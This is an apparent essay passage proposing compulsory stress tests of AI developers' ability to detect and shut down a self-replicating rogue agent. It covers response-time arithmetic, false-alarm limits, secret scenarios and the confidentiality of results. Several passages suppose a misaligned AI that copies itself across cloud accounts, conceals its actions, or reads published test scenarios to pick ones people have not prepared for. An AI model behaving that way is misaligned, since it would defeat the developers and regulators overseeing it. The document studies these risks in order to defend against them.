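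The agent starts as one copy and the number doubles every hour. If the developer cuts off its access after three hours, no new copies can start, but eight are already running. A response team that can remove three an hour finishes before the six-hour limit. If the developer takes eight hours to cut off access, there are 256 copies, and removing them takes about 85 hours. The developer also has to warn the cloud companies by the third hour, because the team needs their help to find the copies.

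A developer could otherwise pass by shutting down everything at the slightest alarm, so some of the runs should be busy days on which nothing is wrong. The pass mark would include a limit on false alarms, such as suspending no more than 1 in 100 innocent customers.

If the developer fails, its agents can no longer open accounts without a person's approval until the developer passes a retest. This is probably better than a fine, which a rich company could just pay. The restriction makes the agents less dangerous, and customers keep the rest of the service.

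A pass would show that the developer's staff, alarms and off switch work, but not that they could catch a real model concealing its actions, because the scripted program doesn't conceal its own.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) in London recommends testing the largest and most complex banks every year and the next tier every other year. AI developers change their systems more often than that. Stix and colleagues want developers to review their safeguards at set intervals and whenever the risks change, so a sensible rule might be an annual test plus another before developers give agents a new kind of permission.

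### If outsiders bear the losses

A bank's capital absorbs its losses, so testing its finances is an important check on its safety. An AI developer could cause a disaster that harms other people far more than it harms the company. A developer with $50 billion in cash might still be unable to stop an AI agent.

That is a good reason to measure response times instead of reserves, and it is also a reason to make the tests compulsory. Suppose a faster way of cutting off access costs $20 million a year and would reduce the loss from an attack by $10 billion. Society benefits from the measure if the chance of an attack is above 0.2% a year. But if the developer would have to pay only $500 million of that $10 billion, the measure saves it money only if the chance is above 4%. At a chance of 1%, the developer would save money by doing nothing, and everyone else would be worse off.

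Even a compulsory test of AI developers can't show that the victims of a disaster would cope. A hospital may get a warning on time but have nobody on duty who knows how to respond. The Bank of England's planned AI scenario addresses this problem for financial firms, but not for hospitals.

### Preparing for the published disaster

Developers could also prepare for the test without becoming safer, as critics fear banks will do with the Federal Reserve's models. Some evidence suggests that banks adjust to the timing of tests. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks cut payments to shareholders in the quarter before a test and paid out more than other banks in the rest of the year. A developer could similarly put extra staff on duty for the week of a test.

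A surprise date would make that harder, and so would drawing from several scenarios. Feldberg (2024), who worked on the 2009 test as a Federal Reserve analyst, told Congress that stress tests should use more than one scenario. If a regulator keeps ten scenarios in reserve and picks two at random, a developer that has prepared for only three of the ten has about a 7% chance of having prepared for both.

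The regulator could still publish the time limits and the general type of event. Developers would then know what they have to be able to do, without knowing which account the intruders will use. If all developers faced the same two scenarios on the same day, their results would also be comparable. However, the regulator would have to keep writing new scenarios, because they would not stay secret through many tests.

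AI adds a reason for secrecy, because a misaligned system might read a published scenario and choose something that people haven't prepared for. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges this and suggests keeping some scenarios private, although its own procedure has the agency publish each one. Secrecy wouldn't help against a system that could find the private scenarios.

### Teaching the attackers

A detailed scenario could give criminals ideas. The Treasury's scenario of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, which *Dark Speculation* reprints, names the street corner and the quantity of radioactive material. An insurer needs the location to work out its losses, but it doesn't need to know how the terrorists got the material.

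An AI data call could make the same distinction. The public form would describe which services fail and for how long, without explaining how the attackers caused the failure. A developer testing its defences needs to know how the attack works, so those details would have to stay confidential, like the details of the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defeat. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the regulator had chosen an easy scenario. Independent experts with security clearance could check for them, but the public would have to trust the experts' judgment.

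A regulator would also have to protect the results, because a finding such as "the developer took 15 hours to disconnect its storage" would be useful to a thief. The regulator could keep that detail secret until the developer has fixed the problem, and then publish both the failure and the result of the retest. If it never published anything, everyone involved could easily forget the lesson.

### When no response is possible

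The hardest objection to these tests concerns disasters from which nobody recovers. Stix and colleagues say that people could do nothing about a strict loss of control, so a test of the response would have nothing to measure.

A test can start before that point. In the scenario about the agent, the regulator measures how quickly the developer notices the first unauthorised account, when there is still only one copy to remove. A developer that fails at this stage should improve, even if nobody knows exactly how a worse disaster would unfold. This only works if people can notice the problem while they can still stop it, which would not be possible if a system hid until it was too late.

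In such cases, only measures taken beforehand are useful, such as not giving a system the access it would need. According to the playbook, some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits and safeguards. A regulator could check that a developer had obeyed such a ban, but a fast response time would not justify lifting it.
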